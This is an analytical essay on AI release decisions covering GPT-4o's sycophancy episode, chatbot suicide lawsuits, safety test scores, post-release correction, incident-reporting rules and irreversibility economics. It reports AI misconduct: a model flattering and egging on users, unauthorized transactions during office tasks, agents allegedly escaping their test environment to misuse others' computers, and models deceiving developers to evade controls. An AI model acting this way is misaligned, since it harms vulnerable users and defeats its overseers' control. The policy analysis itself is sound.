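Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced the old rules. The threshold now concerned the speed of AI progress. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. The model's abilities were above the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than help from AI. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

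On 10 November, Anthropic changed its position and disclosed in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold allows this because it applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. This goes further than "cannot rule out", because Anthropic acted on a forecast before the speed-up had occurred.

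Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic's threshold also refers to a doubling, but in the pace of AI progress more generally, which Anthropic originally compared with the pace from 2018 to 2024. Still, the estimate suggests that at least some of the acceleration was already visible. METR also thought that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

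The consequences of the announcement are less clear than those of the ASL-3 decision. Meeting the threshold does not automatically trigger a pause, because Anthropic's two commitments to delay also depend on its competitors. Since Anthropic based its statement on future models, outsiders can't tell whether any of its existing models counts as "highly capable" under those commitments.

Outside reviewers have had trouble checking the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative about the acceleration because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's summary.

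METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had examined a related part of the Risk Report in October. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

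METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That argument weakens as models become more capable. If models are now improving twice as fast, Anthropic has less time to replace it with one based on its safeguards.

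## Harms that have no release threshold

None of the thresholds described so far would prevent the release of a chatbot that gives bad advice to suicidal teenagers. The three frameworks also set no thresholds for emotional dependence, child sexual exploitation, bias, fraud or privacy violations. Since OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, only Google has a threshold that might cover an influence operation.

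Developers still work on these harms. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) divides the work into four steps: choosing the training data, teaching the model how to answer, testing it before release, and monitoring its use afterwards. Baseline safety tests are part of the third step. In a typical test, OpenAI gives the model a set of difficult messages, and a second model checks each answer against the company's content rules. The score is the share of answers that break no rule. OpenAI publishes many of these scores in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

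A low score doesn't automatically delay a release. OpenAI learned in 2025 that a release can also go wrong when every score looks good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. In a 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

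OpenAI thought one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the main one, which had limited sycophancy.

The update had done well in automated tests before release and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried it with those of other users. But none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The main warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

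Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been fully available for roughly four days, and ChatGPT had about half a billion weekly users at the time.

OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality. Rough measurements or testers' impressions could be enough, even if the A/B tests looked good. This is close to a release condition for ordinary harms, but OpenAI set no threshold score, so outsiders can't tell how bad a problem must be to block a launch.

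### Lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued in court that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he broke the company's terms of use.

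Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs blamed GPT-4o, which they called dangerously sycophantic. By August 2026, OpenAI faced a series of lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety training can become less reliable in long conversations. A model might direct someone to a crisis line at first but give a harmful answer after many messages. A test that grades a single answer could miss this failure.

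### How many users are in distress

In the post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages convert to the following numbers of users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
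|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups can overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates might change. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one unaffected user in 2,000 would add about 400,000 people to the total, equal to most of the figure for psychosis and mania.

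Even perfectly accurate figures would not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because they count people who were in distress while using it, and many of them would have been in distress anyway. In a US government survey for 2023, about 5% of adults reported seriously considering suicide in the past year. Some people probably turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal and it is free and available at night. ChatGPT may have made some of them worse and helped others, and the weekly totals would include both.

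To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different chatbots or none. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a partial version of this comparison, published in March 2025, in which they had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

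### The tests OpenAI added

Alongside the October estimates, OpenAI announced that its baseline safety tests for future models would also cover emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies, such as delusions or mania. It had already tested for self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model from August with an update from 3 October, developed with the help of more than 170 mental-health experts.

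| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores are much lower than they would be for ordinary conversations, and the 27.3% doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed nearly three-quarters of the people who came to it in a crisis. Still, the August version had a serious weakness that nobody measured before its release, because the two new tests didn't exist yet. OpenAI greatly reduced the problem within seven weeks, which suggests it could have done so before the release if it had looked.

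By 2026, OpenAI had also begun testing long conversations. A simulated user tries to draw harmful answers from the model, and OpenAI grades every answer. These tests address the weakness OpenAI had acknowledged after the Raine lawsuit.

### What the companies test before release

The next table gives OpenAI's results for the harms in this section. The first four rows compare the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in August 2026 with the model it replaced, GPT-5.5 Instant. The privacy row compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

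| Harm | Test | New model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Long simulated conversations | 90.1% | 96.7% |
| Emotional dependence | Long simulated conversations | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| Child sexual exploitation | Difficult prompts based on real use | 92.2% | 93.9% |
| Fraud | Prompts about nonviolent illegal behavior in general | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Privacy | Office tasks in which the model could leak data | 95.5% without a leak | 91.2% without a leak |

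The first four rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update. OpenAI found only one of these four changes, the drop on self-harm, to be statistically significant.

Coverage of the other harms is less regular. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes a fairness test, but the card for the August update has no section on bias. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its score for requests involving personal data had risen from 87.6% to 90.8%. The main score tables for GPT-5.6 no longer have a category with that name, and they have none for influence operations.

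OpenAI also tests whether models cause financial harm while doing office work. Without instructions about asking for the user's approval, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 38.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. With the approval rules that users get by default, the rates fell to 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol.

OpenAI has a way to estimate how often a problem will occur in ordinary use, which the difficult test cases can't do. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, it took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each one. An automatic grader then counted the answers that broke the rules. OpenAI predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that bad mental-health answers would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. If ChatGPT gives a billion answers a day, even a rate of 0.02% means 200,000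 bad answers a day.

Despite the rise in sexual content, OpenAI concluded that the model met its "safety bar". It uses the same phrase when it introduces its baseline tests, but doesn't say what score a model needs to meet the bar. It does publish numbers for biology. In one test, a model predicts how well altered virus shells package their contents. The mark for a Critical ability is 0.600, and OpenAI reported that Astra scored 0.528. Passing such a mark doesn't rule out a release either, but readers can see how close the model came and ask what OpenAI did about it.

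Anthropic also reports results without setting a passing score. In a December 2025 post, *Protecting the well-being of our users*, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, and the gap between its two results is a good reason to test long conversations.

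Google comes closest to having a score that would block a release. In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, it reported that the model had met required launch thresholds for child safety, which implies that a model below them would not launch. But Google didn't publish the thresholds or the model's scores. For general content safety, it reported only how much the model had changed from its predecessor, so readers can't work out how often either model fails.

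### A release with a worse self-harm score

OpenAI released an update of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August 2026 and reported the same day that its self-harm score had fallen from 96.7% to 90.1%. The share of unsafe answers in the test had therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI said that it had not seen more bad answers in online experiments, and that it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the test and the experiments gave different results.

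The drop may be less serious than it looks. The test uses deliberately difficult conversations, and the new model still did better than the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 85.2%. OpenAI also found that the update made about 60% fewer factual errors, an improvement that matters to people who ask about their health and that a later release would have delayed.

But an online experiment can easily miss problems in rare conversations. Suppose 100,000 people try a new model for a week. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, about 150 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If one in ten of those conversations were as difficult as those in the test, and each had one critical answer, the old model would give about 0.5 unsafe answers on average and the new one about 1.5. Nobody could tell that difference from chance. A much larger experiment might detect it, but would also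 expose more people to the worse model.

The decision resembles the one over GPT-4o because in both cases evidence from real users looked good but there was a warning from another source. In 2025 the warning was some testers' impression, and in 2026 it was a statistically significant result. After the first case, OpenAI promised that good A/B results would not override such warnings. It could reply that the promise concerned problems like deception and personality, or that it had weighed the self-harm score and found it acceptable. Either reply would be hard to check without a published passing score.

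The August version of Sol also did significantly worse on sexual content, so OpenAI added a filter outside the model to keep graphic material from users. The August card describes no such addition for self-harm.

### Teenagers, violence and influence operations

Twelve days after that update, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that users enter it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. The August card had included the company's first published tests of how its models treat users under 18. Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm and 80.8% on eating disorders, compared with 63.5% for GPT-5.5 Instant on eating disorders. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences from the earlier model, so the test sets may be small.

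An outside assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media group Common Sense Media, was much less favorable. The institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* credits the product with refusing explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parent accounts, the parent accounts received no alerts. OpenAI's high scores and this result can both be correct. OpenAI's baseline test graded the model's answers, so it couldn't detect a missing alert, while the institute tested the whole product that families rely on.

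On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even if their questions look harmless.

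OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI also didn't disclose how many chats it had ended or accounts it had banned. The new report could fill some of these gaps, since OpenAI has promised relevant data and anonymized examples. As announced, though, it will describe what happened after release and won't set a condition for the next release.

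For influence operations, OpenAI relies mainly on finding and banning the people who run them. In October 2026, it announced bans on accounts behind a Russian operation with a fake think tank in Latin America and an Iranian one that had placed almost 100 articles under false names. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The six-category scale measures how far an operation has spread, so this one had already reached a large audience.

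Child sexual abuse material is the harm that companies try hardest to exclude at every stage. OpenAI sets no capability threshold for it, but filters it out of training data, tests models for it and reports attempts to produce it. In November 2026 the company also released a detection tool for other organizations, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

### Whether these harms should have a release condition

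The companies have a reasonable case for keeping these harms out of their frameworks, partly because reviewers' attention is limited. OpenAI set its severity floor so high for the same reason. If its Safety Advisory Group had to review every change in a bias score, it would have less time for the evidence on biological weapons.

These harms are also familiar. Fraud, propaganda and suicide all existed long before chatbots, and banks, election authorities and crisis services have experience with them. OpenAI's "net new" criterion favors dangers that institutions have no experience with.

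Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on context. A question about a dangerous dose of medicine may come from a nurse or from someone who plans to take it, and a model that refuses both is less useful to the nurse. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations where no single message reveals the user's intent, and also checks whether the model refuses harmless requests. A pass mark for safety alone could push developers toward models that refuse too much.

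A capability threshold would work poorly for these harms. Testers measure what a model can do without its refusals, and without safety training almost any capable chatbot could write something that would harm a suicidal person. Nearly every new model would therefore cross the threshold. A company could still make release depend on a test of how the model normally behaves, which is what matters here.

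The main reply to the companies is that a familiar harm can be as permanent as a new one. A suicide is irreversible even if the company restores an earlier model within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A chatbot also repeats the same mistake across many conversations. One bad update changes the answers that hundreds of millions of people get at the same time, whereas counselors at a crisis line make different errors on different nights.

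Small rates can add up when a billion people use a chatbot each week. If 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning, that is 1.5 million people. If the chatbot's answers led to the death of one in 100,000 of that group each week, 15 people would die a week, or 780 a year. Nobody knows the real rate, and the chatbot may well prevent more deaths than it causes. Even if it does, a new version that handles these conversations worse than the old one would lead to deaths that the company could have prevented by keeping the old version a little longer.

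David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and criticized the company's general approach of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He was also concerned about agents that act without permission, so his criticism isn't limited to ordinary harms. It is strongest where a failure can kill someone, because improving the safeguards afterwards doesn't help that person.

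OpenAI already runs the baseline tests before each release, which weakens the objection about limited attention. The main extra burden of a release condition would be delays. A modest rule would prevent a new model from replacing an old one if the new model does significantly worse on self-harm, unless the company first explains the result or adds a safeguard. That rule would have delayed the August version of Sol.

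Applying the same rule to every baseline score would cause too many false alarms. The August card has 11 main scores for harmful content and mental health. If each had a 5% chance of looking worse by luck alone, and the errors were independent, 43% of releases would fail at least one test (1 − 0.95¹¹). A company could limit the rule to harms that can kill and repeat any failed test with new conversations. A model that was no worse would fail a given test twice in only about 1 in 400 releases.

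## What monitoring after release can catch and undo

When a company releases a model without a passing score for some harm, it relies on noticing and correcting that harm after release. The process is much the same for every kind of harm. Someone notices an apparent problem, and the company judges whether it is real and how serious it is. The company then changes a safeguard, closes an account or withdraws the model.

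O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out this process in *Deployment corrections* (2023), which borrows from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. Little public work at the time dealt with what a developer should do once a dangerous model was already in use. They list five kinds of correction:

- Restrict particular users, for example by blocking them.
- Limit how much people can use the model, such as the number of answers per hour.
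- Restrict what the model can do, for example by filtering its answers.
- Prohibit certain uses, such as high-stakes ones.
- Shut the model down.

A developer can combine these measures. A follow-up paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that a developer needs thresholds for applying them, along with continuous logging and monitoring.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented case. A company raises the number of requests that customers can send per hour, which makes it practical to run the model as an agent, and startups build products on it. The company then learns from the press, rather than from its own data, that a political opposition has used such agents to destabilize a small country's government. It restores the old limit, except for approved customers such as emergency services. Several months later, after identifying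 the culprits and adding other protections, it raises the limit again. Tests before the original release could easily have missed this danger, because it arose from a later change.

The exception for emergency services reflects the harm that shutting down a model can do once hospitals or power companies depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallback systems with such customers in advance and include the right to restrict access in their contracts. Without these preparations, a company has a good reason to hesitate to restrict access in an emergency, in addition to its financial and reputational reasons.

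### How delay adds to the harm

A simple formula gives the number of cases that occur before a correction takes effect:

```
cases before correction =
    cases per day × (days to detect + days to respond)
```

Suppose a fault in a model causes 5 cases of serious harm a day. The company takes 20 days to detect the fault and 4 more to assess and respond to it, so 5 × (20 + 4) = 120 cases occur. If refunds or other remedies can undo half of them, the other 60 are permanent. If the cases are deaths, all 120 are permanent.

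In this example, halving the detection time would prevent 50 cases, compared with only 10 for halving the response time. A fast response doesn't help much if nobody notices the fault for weeks. Even a short delay can be serious if enough people use the model, as in the four days before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

The formula assumes a steady rate, which is often too optimistic for misuse because people copy methods that work. If the number of cases per day starts at 5 and doubles every week, about 470 cases occur in the same 24 days. About 170 of them occur during the four days of response, compared with 20 at a steady rate, so responding quickly matters much more when misuse is spreading.

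The time to detect a fault can also depend on how often it causes harm. Suppose a company recognizes a pattern only after learning of ten cases, and it learns of only one case in 50. About 500 cases must then occur before it sees the pattern, which takes 100 days at five cases a day and 500 days at one a day. The total harm before detection is the same at either rate. Scattered deaths after bad medical advice could accumulate in this way. To reduce the total, the company would have to learn of a larger share of cases, through users' complaints, doctors or the families of victims.

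### When the harm comes all at once

The formula doesn't apply to a harm that happens as one large event. If an attack kills 100,000 people in a day, the company may detect its model's role within the hour and shut the model down by evening, but that won't reduce the number of victims and can only prevent a second attack.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how an event can end before the developer notices it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. On this account, OpenAI detected the attack too late to stop it, even though it was still testing the unreleased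 models and so had better access to them than a company has to a customer's work.

But a large harm doesn't always follow quickly from the misuse that leads to it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon must obtain materials, learn laboratory techniques and correct mistakes, which can take months. The harm comes only at the end, so a company that notices the project in time can help to prevent all of it. The condition is:

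```
days to detect + days to respond < days from first misuse to attack
```

With the 24 days from the earlier example, a project that takes 180 days leaves the company 156 days to spare. A long project also gives the company more opportunities to notice it. If each conversation has a 10% chance of drawing attention and the user needs 30 of them, the chance that all 30 go unnoticed is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, compared with 90% for a user who needs only one. The 4% figure assumes that the chances are independent, but whatever hides the first conversation may well hide the rest.

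Monitoring after release can prevent some of the most severe harms, as well as respond to harm that has already happened. It works best against someone who needs the model's help repeatedly.

Once the company detects the project, closing the account cuts off further help, but the user keeps all the information the model has already provided. Late in a project, that may be enough to finish it. The company then has to involve the police, who need time to find the person and gather enough evidence to act, so the days to respond include their work as well as the company's.

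Cyberattacks can leave much less time. In OpenAI's tests, Astra needed less than two days for its browser attack. A company that took 24 days to detect and respond to a similar attack would be more than three weeks late. Safeguards against this kind of misuse have to work during the conversation or shortly afterwards.

### Whether small misuse gives warning

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, argues that biological, chemical and cyber misuse seems relatively low-stakes if the developer hosts the model. Small-scale misuse would probably happen first and be noticed, so the developer could withdraw the model before any large-scale misuse. If this is right, mistakenly releasing a hosted model is much less dangerous than the frameworks' emphasis on pre-release thresholds suggests.

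Far more people can attempt a minor crime than a major attack, so minor crimes are likely to happen first. They can also reveal a weakness in the safeguards that a more dangerous user could have exploited. A developer that closely monitors a hosted model learns things that no test before release can show, because real users try things that testers didn't think of.

Small misuse gives a warning of large misuse only if the developer notices it. Suppose there are on average 50 small misuses for every large one, all at random times. If the developer noticed every small misuse, the chance of a warning before the first large one would be 50 in 51, or 98%. If it notices only one in 20, it notices an average of 2.5 for every large misuse, and the chance of a warning falls to 2.5 in 3.5, or 71%. The chance of a warning early enough to act on is somewhat lower, because the developer needs time to respond.

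The developer also has to recognize what a small incident means. In its complaint against OpenAI, California alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment and were misusing other people's computers. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state counts more than 80 escapes. These are allegations, and they concern agents acting on their own rather than helping a criminal. If the allegations are accurate, many small incidents preceded the large one without leading the company to prevent it.

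Whether small misuse will come before large misuse is harder to predict when the dangerous users are few and patient. A group planning one large attack has reason to avoid a small one that might expose it. The argument that small misuse comes first also depends on it being easier than large misuse by a wide enough margin to appear well before it. A new model that is much more capable than the last could make both possible at once.

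Finally, the smallest possible misuse has to be tolerable. The same commentary notes this limit in a footnote about the evidence OpenAI accepts for its safeguards, which includes how often people got around them in earlier releases. That record is weak evidence of whether one sophisticated team could repeatedly defeat a new model's safeguards. It is useful if the danger comes from a hundred teams and a few successes would be acceptable, but not if even one success would be unacceptable.

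The argument is therefore fairly convincing for fraud and routine hacking, where early cases are common and victims often come forward, but weak for a pathogen that could spread after being released once. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers known threats ranging from a poison that could kill a few people to an agent that could start an epidemic. Small misuse might give useful warning of the poison but not of the epidemic.

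### When someone else holds the weights

Everything so far assumes that the developer can still change or withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models that people use through an interface the developer controls, which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude. For models with published weights, such as Llama 2, they call the restrictions "largely unenforceable".

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer shut the model down. It also can't block people who run private copies, limit their requests or add a filter they can't remove. It has no record of what these users do, so it loses most of its ability to detect misuse. It can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

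In the example with 5 serious cases a day, the developer of a hosted model stopped the harm after 24 days and 120 cases. If the same model had published weights and the rate stayed constant, there would be 1,825 cases in a year. The rate might fall as people moved to newer models or learned to protect themselves, or rise as the method spread. Either way, people outside the company would have to correct the problem. Software makers can repair the flaws that attackers exploit, banks can block suspicious payments, and the police can arrest offenders. These measures can work well against familiar crimes, but they don't change the model.

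A developer can keep the ability to withdraw a model for longer by hosting it for some months before deciding whether to publish the weights. Waiting is valuable because publication can't be undone. The record from those months would still be an imperfect guide to what would happen after publication, because people with the weights could remove safeguards that users of the hosted model had faced.

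Stolen weights create the same problem, and the thief has no reason to announce the theft. The developer may see nothing unusual when it monitors its own service while someone else uses the copy. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers maintain control over access and take particular care when partners hold the weights, because each additional copy could also be stolen.

### What developers must report, and how soon

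A developer that finds a problem can fix its own model, but other companies' models may have the same weakness. Governments also need to know about an incident to warn possible victims or start an investigation. California and the EU have therefore introduced incident reporting requirements.

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

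The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Providers can comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. The Commission added a standard reporting form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the company's incident response under both the California law and the code.

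| What happened | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it reaches the severity floor or a loss of control injures someone | 2 days |
| Theft of model weights | 15 days, if death or injury results | 5 days |
| Serious cyberattack | 15 days, if it reaches the severity floor or a loss of control injures someone | 5 days |
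| Death of one person | 15 days, if it results from weight theft or loss of control | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, on the same conditions as above | 15 days |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | 15 days, if catastrophic risk rises materially | No deadline unless one of the harms above follows |

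The code allows more time to report a death than a cyberattack, so its deadlines don't simply get shorter as the harm gets worse. This may be because a fast report can do more good while an attack is still spreading. Irreversibility also matters. The shortest deadline applies only to disruptions that are both serious and irreversible, and difficulty of reversal is one of the features that help to identify a systemic risk, the code's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

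The two sets of rules differ most clearly on weight theft. Under the code, a developer must report a theft within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody has used the weights yet. The same deadline applies if the model copies out its own weights. Under SB 53, a theft is a critical safety incident only once it results in death or bodily injury. By then the developer has long been unable to withdraw the model, and the authorities have missed the chance to look for the thief before anyone was hurt.

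SB 53's 24-hour reporting rule fills only part of this gap, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Of the statute's four kinds of incident, all but the one in the deception clause require that harm has occurred. A developer that discovers a serious danger before anyone is harmed may therefore have no duty to report it, though it must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

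Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so neither law limits how long a harm can continue unnoticed. In the earlier example, the company detects the fault on day 20 and corrects it on day 24. If the fault causes deaths, the code gives the company until day 30 to report the first death, and SB 53 gives it until day 35 to report an incident the law covers. A report filed then would be too late to help with that fault, but it could still lead other developers to check their models. California limits that benefit by exempting the reports from its public records law. The state can share them with other government bodies, but the public gets only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

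The code does more to help developers notice harm. Companies that sign it agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and others to report them. They must report harm even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model led to it. After the initial report, they provide updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

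### Which harms the reporting rules leave out

A suicide after conversations with a chatbot would generally fall outside SB 53, because one death is far below its severity threshold and bad advice is not a loss of control in the ordinary sense. The EU code covers a single death to which a model contributed indirectly, as well as serious harm to mental health. But a company may dispute that its model contributed, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, and so may conclude that it has nothing to report. The legal terms leave room for such disputes. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the AI Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, and that industry has criticized the resulting confusion.

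Harms that are small individually can escape both sets of rules. If a model helps to defraud a million people of $20 each, the total is $20 million, but no single loss is obviously "serious harm to property". There is also no reporting deadline for emotional dependence that stops short of serious harm to health, or for a near miss, which the code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. A report on a later incident may include data on near misses that seem connected to it. If small misuse gives warning of larger misuse, this omission is unfortunate, because authorities could learn from small cases before a large one occurs.

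The Hugging Face attack was an early test of SB 53. California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The EU code names serious cyberattacks without setting such a threshold, so it would probably have called for a report within five days, if it applies to models still in testing.

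The law's supporters never expected it to be sufficient. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and says California still needs, among other things, better information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A duty to report still depends heavily on the company's honesty. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

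OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the attack, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations that would go considerably further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and make companies prepare verified procedures for shutting their models down. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That power could speed up the response when a company hesitates to withdraw a profitable model, but only if the state learns of the danger in time and the company still controls every copy of the weights.

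## How decision theory, law and engineering treat irreversible harm

Being able to shut a model down is valuable even if the developer never does so, because the developer can then act on what it learns after release. Economists worked out how to value this kind of flexibility in the 1970s, while studying wilderness areas.

### What an irreversible choice costs

Suppose the authorities must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the forest in 30 years. If they keep it, they can still log it later, but they can't undo logging if they learn it was a mistake. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that logging therefore has a disadvantage that a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry reached much the same result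 that year.

Economists call this cost quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Even someone who cares only about average results should pay something to keep a choice open if they will know more later. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, quotes the conditions that Fisher later set out for it:

- The future costs and benefits of the choices are uncertain.
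- The uncertainty is likely to shrink with time.
- At least one of the choices is irreversible.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer can offer a model for two one-year periods. The model has a 10% chance of being harmful. It yields 10 units of benefit a year if it is harmless and −60 if it is harmful. If the developer releases it at the start, everyone knows by the end of the first year whether it is harmful. A model that is not in use yields nothing.

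```
average for a year in which nobody knows the truth:
    0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 3

average for a year in which the developer knows the truth
and keeps a harmful model out of use:
    0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
```

The developer's choices then compare as follows.

| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawable release | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Wait a year, with tests that reveal the truth | 0 | 9 | 9 |
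| Irrevocable release | 3 | 3 | 6 |
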